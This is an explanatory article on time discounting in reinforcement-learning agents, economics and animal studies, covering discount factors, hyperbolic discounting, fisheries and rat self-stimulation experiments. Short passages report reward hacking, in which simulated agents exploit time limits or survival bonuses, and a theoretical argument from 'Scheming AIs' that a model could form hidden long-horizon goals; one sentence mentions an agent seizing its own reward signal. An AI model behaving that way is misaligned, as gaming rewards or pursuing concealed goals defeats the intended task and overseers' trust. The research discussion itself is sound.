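# Future orientation and discounting in agents: how immediate reward can defeat long-run survival

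## What does it mean for an agent to discount the future?

Discounting means valuing a reward less the later it comes. Economists use it to describe how people save and spend, and psychologists use it to describe how people and animals wait for food or money. In computer science, it sets how far ahead a learning program looks. Choices between outcomes at different times are called intertemporal choices. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, trace the subject to the Scottish economist John Rae, who asked in 1834 why some nations save more than others. An agent that discounts steeply can do very well by its own measure while using up, within a few steps, what it needs to keep running.

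### The discounted sum

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with learning from reward, an agent observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number in return. That number is the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and its task is to find the policy that brings in the most reward over time. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the total as a weighted sum, which for a task without a fixed end runs on for ever:

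G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 counts for 90 if it is one step away, 81 if two steps away and about 35 if ten. An agent with γ = 0 is myopic, meaning it considers only its immediate reward, while an agent with γ = 1 gives rewards at all times equal weight. Since the agent seldom knows exactly what will follow from an action, it maximises the expected value of G.

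A γ below 1 keeps the sum finite even when the task never ends, provided the rewards are bounded. It also makes a reward worth more the sooner the agent reaches it. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists other ways to set up the problem: tasks with a fixed number of steps, tasks that stop at a terminal state, and tasks in which the agent maximises its long-run average reward.

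Changing γ alone can change what an agent does. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a fork in a path. The right-hand branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50, so its discounted value is 50γ − 50γ². This value is 0 at γ = 0 and γ = 1, and peaks at 12.5 when γ = 0.5. The agent takes the left-hand branch when γ is very small or very large, and the right-hand one in between. When γ is very small, the gain of 50 counts for little. When it is very large, the loss counts almost as much as the gain. In between, the agent gives the gain enough weight to pursue it and the loss too little weight to stay away. Raising γ a little can therefore lead to a worse choice, measured by the undiscounted total, before raising it further leads to a better one.

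### The effective horizon

The weights 1, γ, γ², … sum to 1/(1−γ). This sum, called the effective horizon, is the usual measure of how far ahead an agent looks. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. For an agent with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth the same as ten undiscounted rewards of 1.

Rewards beyond the effective horizon still carry weight. For the agent with γ = 0.9, about 35% of the total weight lies beyond the tenth step. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon more strictly, as the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen fraction ε of the weight. If ε is 5%, the horizon is 29 steps for the agent with γ = 0.9 and 299 for the agent with γ = 0.99. Under either definition, the horizon is counted from the agent's current step, and its length stays the same as the agent ages.

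The discount factor γ is also hard to interpret without knowing how long each step lasts. A hundred steps take ten seconds for a robot that acts ten times a second, but more than three months for an agent that decides once a day.

### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

The weight γᵗ on a reward t steps away falls by the same proportion with every step, which is why this kind of discounting is called exponential. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed the model in 1937, using a discount rate ρ in place of γ, where γ = 1/(1+ρ). A rate of 5% a year corresponds to a γ of about 0.95. Frederick and colleagues recount that Samuelson thought it completely arbitrary to assume that people behave this way, but that economists adopted the model almost at once, largely because it was simple and resembled compound interest.

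Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1+kt), where k sets the steepness. The curve drops fast at first and then flattens. With k = 1, a reward loses half its weight in the first step, while the exponential agent with γ = 0.9 takes off only a tenth. From the 34th step on, however, the hyperbolic agent gives a reward more weight than the exponential agent does, and at 100 steps it gives several hundred times more. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) cites a large body of evidence that humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons discount in roughly this way.

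With k = 1, the hyperbolic weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and this tail is long enough that their sum grows without limit. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* that, in continuous time, an agent with this curve and a steady positive reward has infinite total value. Such an agent has no effective horizon in the sense above, even though it looks very impatient from one day to the next.

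### Preference reversal

Suppose an agent discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 per day and can have either 50 now or 100 in three days. The 100 is worth 100/(1+3) = 25 to it now, so it takes the 50. If both rewards are delayed by another ten days, the smaller one is worth 50/11, about 4.5, and the larger one 100/14, about 7.1, so the agent prefers to wait for the 100. If it keeps the same discount curve as the days go by, it will plan to wait and then change its mind, which is called a preference reversal. The two rewards are worth the same when the smaller one is two days away (50/3 against 100/6), and after that the agent prefers the smaller one.

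An exponential discounter never changes its preference between the two rewards as they get closer. It compares 50γᵗ with 100γᵗ⁺³, where t is the delay to the smaller reward. The factor γᵗ cancels, so the choice depends only on whether 100γ³ is greater than 50. Whatever the delay, the agent waits for the larger reward if γ is above about 0.79 and takes the smaller one if γ is lower.

| Discounter | 50 now | 100 in 3 days | 50 in 10 days | 100 in 13 days |
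|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | **50** | 25 | 4.5 | **7.1** |
| Exponential, γ = 0.7 | **50** | 34.3 | **1.4** | 1.0 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.8 | 50 | **51.2** | 5.4 | **5.5** |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | **50** | 42.9 | 15.0 | **25.7** |

The last row uses a simpler function related to the hyperbola. It discounts exponentially (here with γ = 0.95) and also reduces every reward that is not immediate by a fixed fraction (here half). *It will be worth it, in the end* shows that this function produces the same kind of reversal.

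Fedus and colleagues credit the economist Robert Strotz with the general result, from 1955, that among discount functions that depend only on the delay, only the exponential keeps choices consistent over time. The result assumes that γ stays fixed. Frederick and colleagues point out that an agent that discounts exponentially at one rate today and another tomorrow can still reverse its choices. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* mentions that reversals can also occur if the smaller reward loses value at a faster rate than the larger one.

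Experimenters have observed preference reversals in both people and pigeons. Frederick and colleagues note that many experimenters ask people both questions in one sitting and only assume that someone who prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30 would switch when the thirtieth day came. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior* describes a study by Read and Van Leeuwen in which the same people chose twice. They picked healthy snacks more often when choosing a week ahead than when the snacks were in front of them. The review also cites later studies that dispute the hyperbolic account of such reversals.

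### What looks like discounting

An agent may take a small reward now for several reasons, and caring less about later rewards is only one of them. Frederick and colleagues call that attitude "time preference". The agent knows that the later reward will come and what it will be worth, but still values it less. They use "time discounting" more broadly, to cover any reason for caring less about a future consequence. An observer often cannot tell from the choice alone which reason the agent had.

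An agent may instead appear to discount the future because it cannot see far enough ahead to plan. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) models agents that are perfectly patient but bad at forecasting. Such an agent forms a noisy estimate of what a future event will be worth, and the noise grows with the delay. The agent allows for this by relying less on the estimate and more on its prior expectations when the event is further away. If the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay t, the weight on the estimate is 1/(1+αt), which is the hyperbolic discounting formula. Here α is the noise variance for one period divided by the variance of the agent's prior expectations.

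The agents in this model also reverse their preferences, but they do so because they know more as the event gets closer. They therefore have no wish to bind themselves in advance, whereas a hyperbolic discounter that foresees its own reversal has a reason to. Better information would make these agents act more patiently but would not change a pure time preference. In practice, limited information about the future and pure time preference may well occur together. *Exploring future thinking processes in intertemporal choice and delay discounting* reports on a review of patients with Alzheimer's disease, depression or post-traumatic stress disorder, in whom steeper discounting accompanied difficulty in imagining future events.

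Engineers sometimes build in the same caution deliberately. *POMRL* (2022) considers agents that plan with a model of the world estimated from data. When data are scarce, an agent can get the best results by planning with a lower γ than the one used to evaluate those results, because errors in the model do more damage over a long plan. As the data accumulate, the best planning horizon gets longer. A low γ in an agent's planner may therefore reflect an inaccurate model, in which case we can infer little from it about what the designer wanted the agent to achieve.

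Or the agent may expect not to be there when the reward arrives. If there is a fixed chance of 1−γ that everything ends at each step, the chance of lasting t steps is γᵗ, which is exactly the exponential weight. So γ = 0.99 can stand for an agent that cares slightly less about each later step or for one that cares equally about all of them and faces a 1% risk of death per step. The arithmetic is identical, but the second agent ought to change its behaviour when it moves somewhere safer. Rae thought people did. He wrote that the inhabitants of places with deadly climates, such as the West Indies, spent profusely, and that the same people lived economically once they settled in healthy parts of Europe. (When the agent does not know the size of the risk, the weights can become hyperbolic, which is a matter for the question of why agents discount at all.)

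Training an agent in short episodes does not necessarily give it short-term aims. An episode is a stretch of interaction after which the trainer resets the environment, and its effect on the agent's aims can depend on how the learning rule treats the time after the cut-off. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward in episodes of only 200 steps. When the learning rule added the estimated value of continuing past the cut-off, instead of treating that value as zero, the robot learned to hop for at least a million steps. When they made the time limit part of the task and let the agent see how much time remained, it learned to throw itself forward and fall just before time ran out, because this gained some distance and falling carried no penalty.

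*Scheming AIs* (2023) considers a model rewarded for collecting gold coins within ten minutes. The model could come to want as many coins as possible over all time, because that goal may earn just as much reward within the ten minutes and nothing in the training penalises the model for caring about later coins. This is a theoretical argument with no experiment to support it.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes a test for learners that are supposed to care only about the present step. One action raises the reward now but lowers it at the next step, so an agent that looks ahead has a reason to avoid it. According to *Scheming AIs*, simple agents trained with a standard method took the immediate gain, as a truly myopic agent would.

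### Reward, survival, pleasure and pain

The discounted sum has no term for the agent's own survival, so staying alive matters to the agent only through the rewards it can then collect. The hopping robot that falls at the finish has maximised its reward, but it would be in trouble if the simulation continued. Pardo and colleagues also saw an agent stay upright without making progress. Their simulated tasks can include a bonus for staying alive, and this agent, which could not see the clock, learned to stand still and collect it. Evolution is a looser parallel. It selected for reproductive fitness, as *Scheming AIs* observes, but people ended up pursuing pleasure and status, and they sometimes use contraception.

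Whether an agent has a reason to stay alive depends on the reward assigned to death. The usual convention in reinforcement learning, which Murphy follows, is a terminal state that the agent cannot leave and in which every reward is zero. This zero makes the sign of other rewards matter. If an agent can never die, adding 5 to every reward raises the value of every policy by 5/(1−γ). This changes none of its choices, so it doesn't matter whether the rewards are all positive or all negative. If the agent can die and the reward for death stays at zero, adding 5 to every reward it receives while alive can change whether it prefers life or death. For example, a life with a reward of −3 at every step is worse than death, but adding 5 raises the reward to 2 and makes life better. If the reward were −10, adding 5 would still leave life worse than death.

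We can then call positive reward pleasure and negative reward pain, without claiming that the agent feels anything. A pleasure maximiser is an agent whose rewards are all zero or above, and a pain minimiser is one whose rewards are all zero or below. No outcome is worse than death for a pleasure maximiser, and none is better for a pain minimiser.

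## How can pursuing immediate reward kill the agent that pursues it?

A pleasure maximiser may choose a fatal action if it brings enough pleasure first, even though death itself brings none. Discounting makes the value the agent places on the rest of its life finite, and the more steeply the agent discounts, the less immediate pleasure is needed to outweigh that value.

### A fatal prize

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step for as long as it lives, and someone offers it a one-time prize of 20 that will kill it. If it takes the prize, it gets 20 now and nothing afterwards. If it refuses, the rest of its life is worth 1/(1−γ), where γ is its discount factor. With γ = 0.9 that is 10, so it takes the prize. With γ = 0.99 it is 100, so it refuses. Both agents know the prize is fatal and calculate correctly.

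The agent takes a fatal prize P whenever P is greater than 1/(1−γ). For a prize of 20, it switches from taking to refusing at γ = 0.95. Raising γ further protects it against larger prizes but never against all of them. At γ = 0.999, it still takes any prize above 1,000 and dies. If the offer stays open, an agent that would take the prize at all takes it immediately. At γ = 0.9, taking the prize of 20 now is worth 20, while waiting one step is worth 19, because the agent gets a reward of 1 now and a prize discounted to 18.

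Whether an agent with hyperbolic discounting refuses the prize depends on how long it expects to live. If k = 1 and the agent expects to live forever, it refuses every finite prize, because the value of its life has no limit. But that value grows so slowly that the agent would refuse the prize of 20 only if it expected to live about 272 million more steps. An exponential agent with γ = 0.99 refuses it with only 23 steps left.

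### Death at a delay

Few things kill at once. Suppose instead that the agent gets a bonus b on top of its usual reward of 1 for each of the next T steps, and then dies. This bargain is worth (1+b)(1−γᵀ)/(1−γ), against 1/(1−γ) for living on. The agent accepts when

b > γᵀ/(1−γᵀ)

Here γᵀ is the share of the life's discounted value that lies after the death, and 1−γᵀ is the share that comes before it. The bonus has to make up for the first out of the second. The smallest bonus that tempts the agent falls quickly as the death moves further away:

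| Steps until death | Bonus needed at γ = 0.9 | Bonus needed at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 99 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 9.5 |
| 30 | 0.044 | 2.84 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.58 |

The first row is the fatal prize again, since a bonus of 9 on top of the usual 1 makes 10. If death comes after 30 steps, the agent with γ = 0.9 accepts it for a bonus of less than 5% of its usual reward at each step, while the agent with γ = 0.99 requires a bonus of nearly three times its usual reward. With a bonus of 0.05 per step, the first agent gains 1.5 over the 30 steps, before discounting. If it would otherwise have lived to step 1,000, it loses 970, also before discounting.

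The agent soon has reason to regret this deal. At the start, the deal with a bonus of 0.05 is worth 10.05, slightly more than the 10 the agent would get from living on. Two steps later, what remains of the deal is worth 9.95, and from then on the agent would give up the bonus to escape if it could. From the start, the agent would have most liked to collect the bonus for a while and then get out, so this isn't a preference reversal. It accepted because the offer included no way out and the death was far enough off to count for very little.

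### Selling off a living resource

The owner of a fish stock or a forest has the same kind of choice, between a small yield every year for as long as enough of it remains and a large one-time gain from selling it all. Economists in the 1950s and 1960s mostly blamed overfishing on open access, where nobody owns the fish and each crew has a reason to catch them before another crew does. Language models that share a simulated resource can run it down too. But in 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark showed that even a single owner who discounts steeply enough may fish a stock below the level that gives the largest sustainable catch, contradicting a 1962 study of Pacific halibut that had ruled this out at any discount rate. The University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish* (2007) quotes his warning that an owner "might actually prefer extermination to conservation" to maximise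 profit.

A stock that would sell for 100 today and grows by 3% a year can provide 3 a year forever if its owner harvests only the growth. An owner who discounts at 5% a year values that income at 3/0.05 = 60, and so gains 40 by selling everything now. Waiting to sell doesn't help, because the stock grows by only 3% a year while the owner discounts at 5%. A sale in ten years would be worth about 82.5 today. The owner would keep the stock only with a yearly discount factor γ above 1/1.03, or about 0.971.

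This arithmetic leaves out two things that matter in a real fishery, the way growth depends on the size of the stock and the cost of catching the fish. Munro and Sumaila (2015), in *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*, set out a standard model that includes both. Growth in that model is

F(x) = r·x·(1 − x/G)

where x is the size of the stock, r is its maximum growth rate and G is the largest stock the waters can support. A small stock grows at nearly the rate r, and a full one does not grow at all. If catching a fish costs the same however many are left, the owner should fish the stock down until one more fish left in the water would add to yearly growth at exactly the discount rate δ. That point is where r(1 − 2x/G) = δ. With r at 3%, an owner who does not discount stops at half of G, where growth is fastest. One who discounts at 1% stops at a third of G. For an owner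 who discounts at 5% there is no stopping point, because even the last few fish grow by only 3% a year. If the last fish still sells for more than it costs to catch, extinction is then the most profitable course.

Clark's own 1973 condition, which Struben quotes in *Decision rules and assumptions in overexploitation of renewable resources*, is stricter. Under it, extinction follows whenever the discount rate is more than twice the maximum growth rate. The owner in the example does not meet this condition, since 5% is less than twice 3%.

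Harvest costs can produce this factor of two. Suppose the first fish sold from the stock of 100 earns a profit of 1, and the profit per fish falls evenly to zero as the fish become scarce and harder to catch. Selling everything now brings 50, because the average profit is a half. Harvesting the yearly growth from a full stock brings 3 a year, which is worth 60 at a discount rate of 5%, so the owner keeps the fish. At 6% the two options are worth the same, and above 6% the owner sells. Struben uses a maximum growth rate of about 10% a year for the blue whale, Clark's main example, so the stricter condition would require a discount rate above 20%.

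Researchers disagree about whether real owners ever face such a choice. In 2007 the economists Quentin Grafton and Tom Kompas and the fisheries scientist Ray Hilborn studied two Pacific tuna stocks and Australia's tiger prawn and orange roughy fisheries. According to the University of Washington, they found that fishing became unprofitable long before the fish ran out. Profits were highest when stocks were larger than the usual management target, because fleets then needed 20 to 30% less effort for about the same catch.

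Clark and his colleagues replied in 2010, and the main issue was how the catch depends on fishing effort and the size of the stock. In Grafton and colleagues' model, the catch is proportional to Eᵅxᵝ, where E is effort and x is the size of the stock. A low β means that fish remain easy to catch when few are left, as with species that swim in dense schools. Clark showed that extinction can be the best course in this model at some prices, costs and discount rates if α and β add up to 1 or less, but never if they add up to more than 1. According to Munro and Sumaila, Grafton and colleagues had estimated a sum of exactly 1 for one of their fisheries.

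A patient owner may also drive a stock to extinction. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, considered species that die out once their numbers fall below some minimum. If the stock starts small enough, the owner does best to harvest all of it at any discount rate. However, Fraser, Roberts and Brock, in *The economics of species extinction*, report that many researchers doubt that harvesting alone often wipes out a species, since the last animals cost so much to find. More often, extinction results from overharvesting combined with another cause, such as habitat loss.

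Liquidation can be profitable for Clark's owner, who outlives the fish and can put the money into something that grows faster. An agent that has to live on the stock has no such alternative. If it discounts steeply enough to use up the stock anyway, it accepts the delayed death described above in exchange for the extra harvest.

### Three causes of self-destruction

All the agents so far had accurate information about the consequences of their choices. The agent with γ = 0.9 preferred the prize to the rest of its life, and more information about the prize would not change its choice, though a smaller prize or a higher γ would.

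An agent can also destroy itself because it fails to foresee the result. An agent with γ = 0.99 will take the prize of 20 if it believes the prize is harmless. A correct warning would save this agent, but more patience would not. People make this kind of mistake even with resources they do not share. Struben cites experiments by Moxnes in which people managing fisheries and reindeer herds kept overexploiting them, and attributes much of this to misjudged delays and feedback.

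Pursuing reward can also kill an agent when the reward no longer tracks survival. Animals find food rewarding because ancestors that sought food survived and reproduced. If something else produces the same reward without feeding the animal, the animal may pursue it and starve. An artificial agent that seized control of its own reward signal could likewise neglect what it needs to survive.

Pursuing a reward that no longer tracks survival does not necessarily kill the agent, however. Suppose an agent gets the same high reward at every step it spends pressing a lever and nothing while it eats. It must now start a meal lasting m steps or starve. If it keeps pressing, it collects m more rewards and dies. If it eats, it loses those m rewards but collects all the later ones. The size of the reward cancels out of this comparison. Leaving aside later meals, the agent eats if γᵐ is greater than a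 half. With γ = 0.9 it will stop for a meal of up to 6 steps, and with γ = 0.99 for one of up to 68. However strong the reward, an agent that looks far enough ahead and knows that it will starve has a reason to eat, because it must survive to keep pressing the lever. The agent starves only if it also discounts steeply or fails to see the danger.

### Rats that gave up food for brain stimulation

In 1958 the psychologist James Olds reported that rats with an electrode in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain that helps control hunger and thirst, pressed a lever for pulses of current until they were exhausted. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) helps explain why such a current can compete with food. In that study, every rat that started to eat when current reached a site also pressed at high rates to stimulate that site. The rats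 often pressed more when they had gone without food.

Two 1965 papers tested this stimulation directly against food. Spies gave hungry rats repeated choices between the two. Rats with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus preferred stimulation even after long periods without food, while rats with electrodes elsewhere did not. Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, let hungry rats press levers freely and also reported self-starvation, which they judged mainly by body weight.

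The two papers offered different explanations for this, but in both the current interfered with hunger. Spies suggested that the current set off the signals that normally follow a meal, so the rat no longer felt a need to eat. Routtenberg and Lindy suggested that the current changed the rat's temperature and blood sugar and made it more active, all of which can reduce eating.

Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, tested 16 rats that reliably pressed a lever for brain stimulation. They kept the rats without water for 23 and a half hours a day, then put them for 30 minutes in a box with a water lever on one wall and a stimulation lever on the opposite wall. After four days, they repeated the procedure with food instead of water. Eight rats almost completely neglected the water and later neglected the food too. The other eight kept up their intake of both.

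Rossi and Stutz then tested whether the current had dulled the rats' hunger or thirst. They had recorded when each rat stimulated itself, and they replayed the same pattern of current to it while only the food or water lever worked. The rats did not press less for food or water, as they would have if the current had dulled hunger or thirst. In a separate check, the current did not make any rat eat, drink or gnaw. Rossi and Stutz concluded that the rats had given up food and water because they preferred a strong, immediate reward.

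The eight that deprived themselves had also pressed faster for stimulation before the competition began. Seven of them, and none of the other eight, had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that carries much of the brain's reward signalling. Rossi and Stutz pointed out that they could not separate the strength of the reward from the location of the electrodes.

This is good evidence that a reward can lose its connection with survival while hunger still works normally, but weaker evidence that the animals would have let themselves die. The competition lasted only four days at a time, and Rossi and Stutz then let the rats recover. More importantly, the rats could eat or drink only during the same half hour in which they could stimulate themselves, so time spent on one left less for the other. A rat with food in its cage all day could have done both. The schedule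 may cause some of the harm even without brain stimulation, since in 1967 Routtenberg and Kuznesof described rats on restricted feeding that starved themselves when they had access to a running wheel.

We also cannot tell from the experiment how much of the preference came from discounting. A rat that pressed for current instead of food may have cared little about the next day, or it may not have known that it was starving.

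### Rats with unlimited cocaine or heroin

In 1985, Michael Bozarth and Roy Wise, at Concordia University in Montreal, put catheters into the jugular veins of 23 rats and let them inject themselves with cocaine or heroin for a month. NZPA-Reuter's *Cocaine believed more lethal than heroin* reported that 90% of the rats on cocaine died, compared with 36% of those on heroin. The rats on cocaine tended to stop grooming and lost up to 47% of their body weight, while those on heroin kept grooming and maintained their weight.

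Peele and DeGrandpre (1998), in *Cocaine and the Concept of Addiction*, add that every rat offered heroin began taking it, but only 83% of those offered cocaine did. Together, these percentages are consistent with 11 rats offered heroin, of which four died, and 12 offered cocaine, of which ten took it and nine of those died. One more or one fewer death would have changed either death rate by about ten percentage points.

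The deaths alone do not show that the rats chose pleasure over survival. Cocaine suppresses appetite and is poisonous in large doses, so a rat may lose weight and die even if it does not prefer the drug to food. Surroundings can also affect how deadly a dose is. In *Cocaine fatalities increased by restraint stress*, Pudiak and Bozarth injected rats with the same moderate dose every day, so the rats did not control how much they received. Within five days, 17% of the rats that were only injected had died, compared with 58% of those that were also restrained for half an hour after each injection.

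Peele and DeGrandpre mainly object that the best-known experiments left the animals with very little else to do. The monkeys in three similar studies lived in small cubicles and wore harnesses that limited their movement. The drug was strong, fast-acting and always available for little effort. When experimenters changed these conditions, the results changed. In a 1986 study by Dworkin and colleagues, rats with unlimited access to cocaine all died within 28 days. Other rats began with unlimited access but could later take the drug only every other hour, and none had died when the study ended after 90 to 120 days.

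The rats on alternate hours could easily have kept up their intake by pressing twice as fast. Instead they pressed less, and took only a quarter as much as the rats with unlimited access. Peele and DeGrandpre take this as evidence that the rats were not trying to get as much of the drug as they could. They think that a large dose drives the rat to keep pressing, and that an enforced break interrupts this. When Fitch and Roberts gave rats unlimited access to cocaine at three strengths, only the highest led to erratic, self-destructive use, and at the lowest the rats did not even take the drug reliably. If an hour's break or a weaker solution can keep a rat alive, a fixed preference for cocaine over life is a poor explanation of why the others died.

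The evidence on cages is less direct. In a study Peele worked on with Bruce Alexander, rats that shared a large cage drank an eighth as much sweetened morphine solution as rats kept alone in small ones. Both the space and the company made a difference. But Peele and DeGrandpre acknowledge that drinking morphine is a milder experience than injecting cocaine, so we can't conclude that a bigger cage would have saved the rats in Montreal.

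In earlier work summarised by *Extended heroin access increases heroin choices over a potent nondrug alternative* (2013), rats could choose between a cocaine injection and saccharin-sweetened water, and relatively few preferred the cocaine. Rats chose heroin more often when they had longer access to it. Rhesus monkeys, however, have chosen cocaine over food. How strongly a drug competes with what an animal needs to survive seems to depend on the drug, how long the animal has been taking it and what else is available.

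## Why would evolution or an engineer build an agent that discounts?

Evolution or an engineer might build an agent that discounts because later rewards are riskier than immediate ones and harder to learn about. Animals that put off having young can also leave fewer descendants than those that breed early. However, an agent that discounts may sacrifice its life for a reward or use up the resources it lives on.

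### A known risk

A fixed risk of death at each step gives later rewards the same weights as exponential discounting, so a 5% risk corresponds to a discount factor γ of 0.95. Fedus and colleagues show that an agent facing this risk and an immortal agent that discounts at this rate put the same value on every action under every policy, so an observer cannot tell them apart by their choices. For both, a reward about 14 steps away has half the weight of an immediate one, and the effective horizon is 20 steps, which is also the mortal agent's life expectancy.

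The reward may also disappear while the agent lives on. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, describe a blackbird that waits for raspberries to ripen while a flock of crows may come and eat them all. If the crows are equally likely to arrive at any moment, the bird should discount the berries exponentially, at the crows' arrival rate. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* applies the same reasoning to a lender, who should charge interest in line with the borrower's chance of defaulting. The term "hazard rate" covers both the agent's death and the loss of the reward.

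### An unknown risk

*On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) showed that an agent that does not know the hazard rate should use a discount rate that falls as the delay grows. Suppose an animal moves to a new valley where the daily risk of death is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. The average is 10%, so the animal should discount the first day's delay by 10%. But its chance of surviving ten days is 51%, compared with 35% if the risk were certain to be 10%, and its chance of surviving fifty days is 30%, compared with 0.5%. If the animal lives that long, the daily risk is almost certainly 1%, so each further day of delay should reduce a reward's weight by only about 1%.

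Sozou's derivation replaces the two possible risks with a continuous range. If the hazard rate is λ, the chance of surviving for a time t is exp(−λt). The agent does not know λ, but believes that small values are more likely than large ones, with the probability density

p(λ) = (1/k)·exp(−λ/k)

The average hazard under this belief is k. To find its overall chance of surviving, the agent multiplies the survival chance for each λ by the probability of that λ and adds up the results:

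s(t) = ∫ (1/k)·exp(−λ/k)·exp(−λt) dλ = (1/k)·∫ exp(−λ(1/k + t)) dλ

Both integrals run from zero to infinity. The integral of exp(−aλ) over that range is 1/a, and here a = 1/k + t. Therefore

s(t) = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1+kt)

This is the hyperbolic discount function, and its steepness k is the agent's average estimate of the risk. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* points out that Sozou's account rules out a dislike of waiting as an explanation for discounting, because it values a delayed reward purely by the subjective chance of getting it.

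The shape of the curve depends on the agent's belief about the hazard. If every hazard between 0 and k is equally likely, the weight becomes (1−exp(−kt))/(kt), which also falls more slowly than an exponential at long delays but is not a hyperbola. Sozou's belief gives so much probability to tiny hazards that the agent's expected lifespan is infinite, which is why hyperbolic weights can add up without limit. Schultheis and colleagues show that a related family of beliefs, with less probability close to zero, gives a similar curve with a finite sum.

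### What the agent learns by surviving

Each step the agent survives is evidence that its surroundings are safe. Under Sozou's belief, its estimate of the hazard falls from k to k/(1+kt) after t steps. An agent that starts with an estimate of 5% per step lowers it to 2.5% after 20 steps and to 1.25% after 60. It still discounts hyperbolically, but with the new estimate in place of k.

The agent becomes more patient as it survives, because its k falls. The agent in the earlier example starts with k = 1 per day and can have 50 now or 100 in three days. On its first day it values the 100 at 25, so it takes the 50. If it gets the same offer after surviving ten days, its k has dropped to 1/11, so it values the 100 at 78.6 and waits.

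The same learning removes the preference reversal. On the first day, the agent values 50 in ten days at 4.5 and 100 in thirteen days at 7.1, so it plans to wait for the larger reward. On the tenth day, the values are 50 and 78.6. Both have grown by the same factor, so the agent carries out its plan. It would change its mind only if it returned to its original belief each morning instead of learning from having survived.

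Dasgupta and Maskin raised this objection to using Sozou's account to explain preference reversals. They go further and argue that the agent should become more determined to stick to its plan. In the example, the gap between the two values does widen, but their ratio stays the same.

Their own explanation is that the agent does not know when a reward will arrive. Suppose the blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush worth 100 that is due to ripen on day 10, or a blackberry bush worth 150 that is due on day 20. Crows arrive at a rate of 10% a day. Judged from the start, each bush has a 4% chance of ripening on any given day before its due date. At the start the raspberries are worth 47 to the bird and the blackberries 56, largely because the blackberries may well ripen long before day 20. As the days pass and nothing ripens, early ripening becomes less likely. This matters more for the blackberries,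 which are worth more and have longer to go. Between days 5 and 6 the raspberries become the better choice, and by day 10 they are worth 100 and the blackberries 82.

The bird gains by switching, so an animal with an inherited urge to switch would do well in surroundings like these and badly in an experiment where the larger reward always arrives on time.

### Hyperbolic agents built from exponential learners

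Most reinforcement learning algorithms need exponential discounting. They estimate the value of a situation as the reward now plus a discount factor γ times the estimated value of the next situation, which is correct only if each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the same γ. In 2019, Fedus and colleagues got around this by training one neural network to estimate values for many discount factors at once and combining the estimates into a hyperbolic value. This works because the average of γᵗ over all values of γ between 0 and 1 is 1/(1+t), the hyperbola with k = 1, and a weighted average gives the hyperbola for any other k.

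They first tested this in a simple simulation called Pathworld. The agent chooses one of several paths, where path i is i² steps long and ends with a reward of i. The agent trains with hyperbolic discounting but no hazard. In each test episode, it faces a hidden hazard rate drawn at random from Sozou's distribution, with an average of 5% per step.

The hyperbolic agent estimated the value of the paths almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of 0.002. The best agent with a single γ had an error of 0.566. A tenth path, 100 steps long with a reward of 10, would be worth 1.67, but an agent with γ = 0.975 would value it at 0.80. That agent still picked the best path, so its errors would have mattered only if that path had been closed. The hyperbolic agent's accuracy depended on having roughly the right k. Its error rose to 0.493 when Fedus and colleagues doubled k and to 0.814 when they halved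 it, so it no longer clearly improved on the best single γ.

The second test used 19 Atari video games. The hyperbolic agent did better than Rainbow, a strong learning algorithm of the time, on 14 of them. Fedus and colleagues then built an agent that learned the same set of values but chose its actions with ordinary exponential discounting, and it did not perform significantly differently. The improvement came from learning about several horizons at once, which apparently helped the network represent the game better. There was little reason to expect hyperbolic choice itself to matter, since these games have no hidden hazard that changes from one episode to the next.

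The agent also behaves the same way no matter how long it has survived. In 2022, Schultheis and colleagues removed this limitation with a method that makes a situation's value depend on how much time has passed. They tested it on two simulated problems.

### Early and late offspring

Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, and in a growing population a child born earlier counts for more. If the population grows by 2% a year, a child born next year will make up a share of it about 2% smaller than a child born now would, so even an animal that was certain to survive would discount. The risk that the parent dies before next year is a second reason to discount. *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (Robson and Samuelson, 2008) shows that when individuals' risks are independent, selection favours exponential discounting at a rate equal to the population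 growth rate plus the death rate.

In this model, a higher death rate does not raise the discount rate. If more animals die and the survivors have no more young than before, the population's growth rate falls by as much as the death rate rises, so the sum of the two, which sets the discount rate, stays the same. This result applies to the preferences that selection produces in a whole population over many generations, so it is consistent with the rule that an individual in danger should discount more than one in safety.

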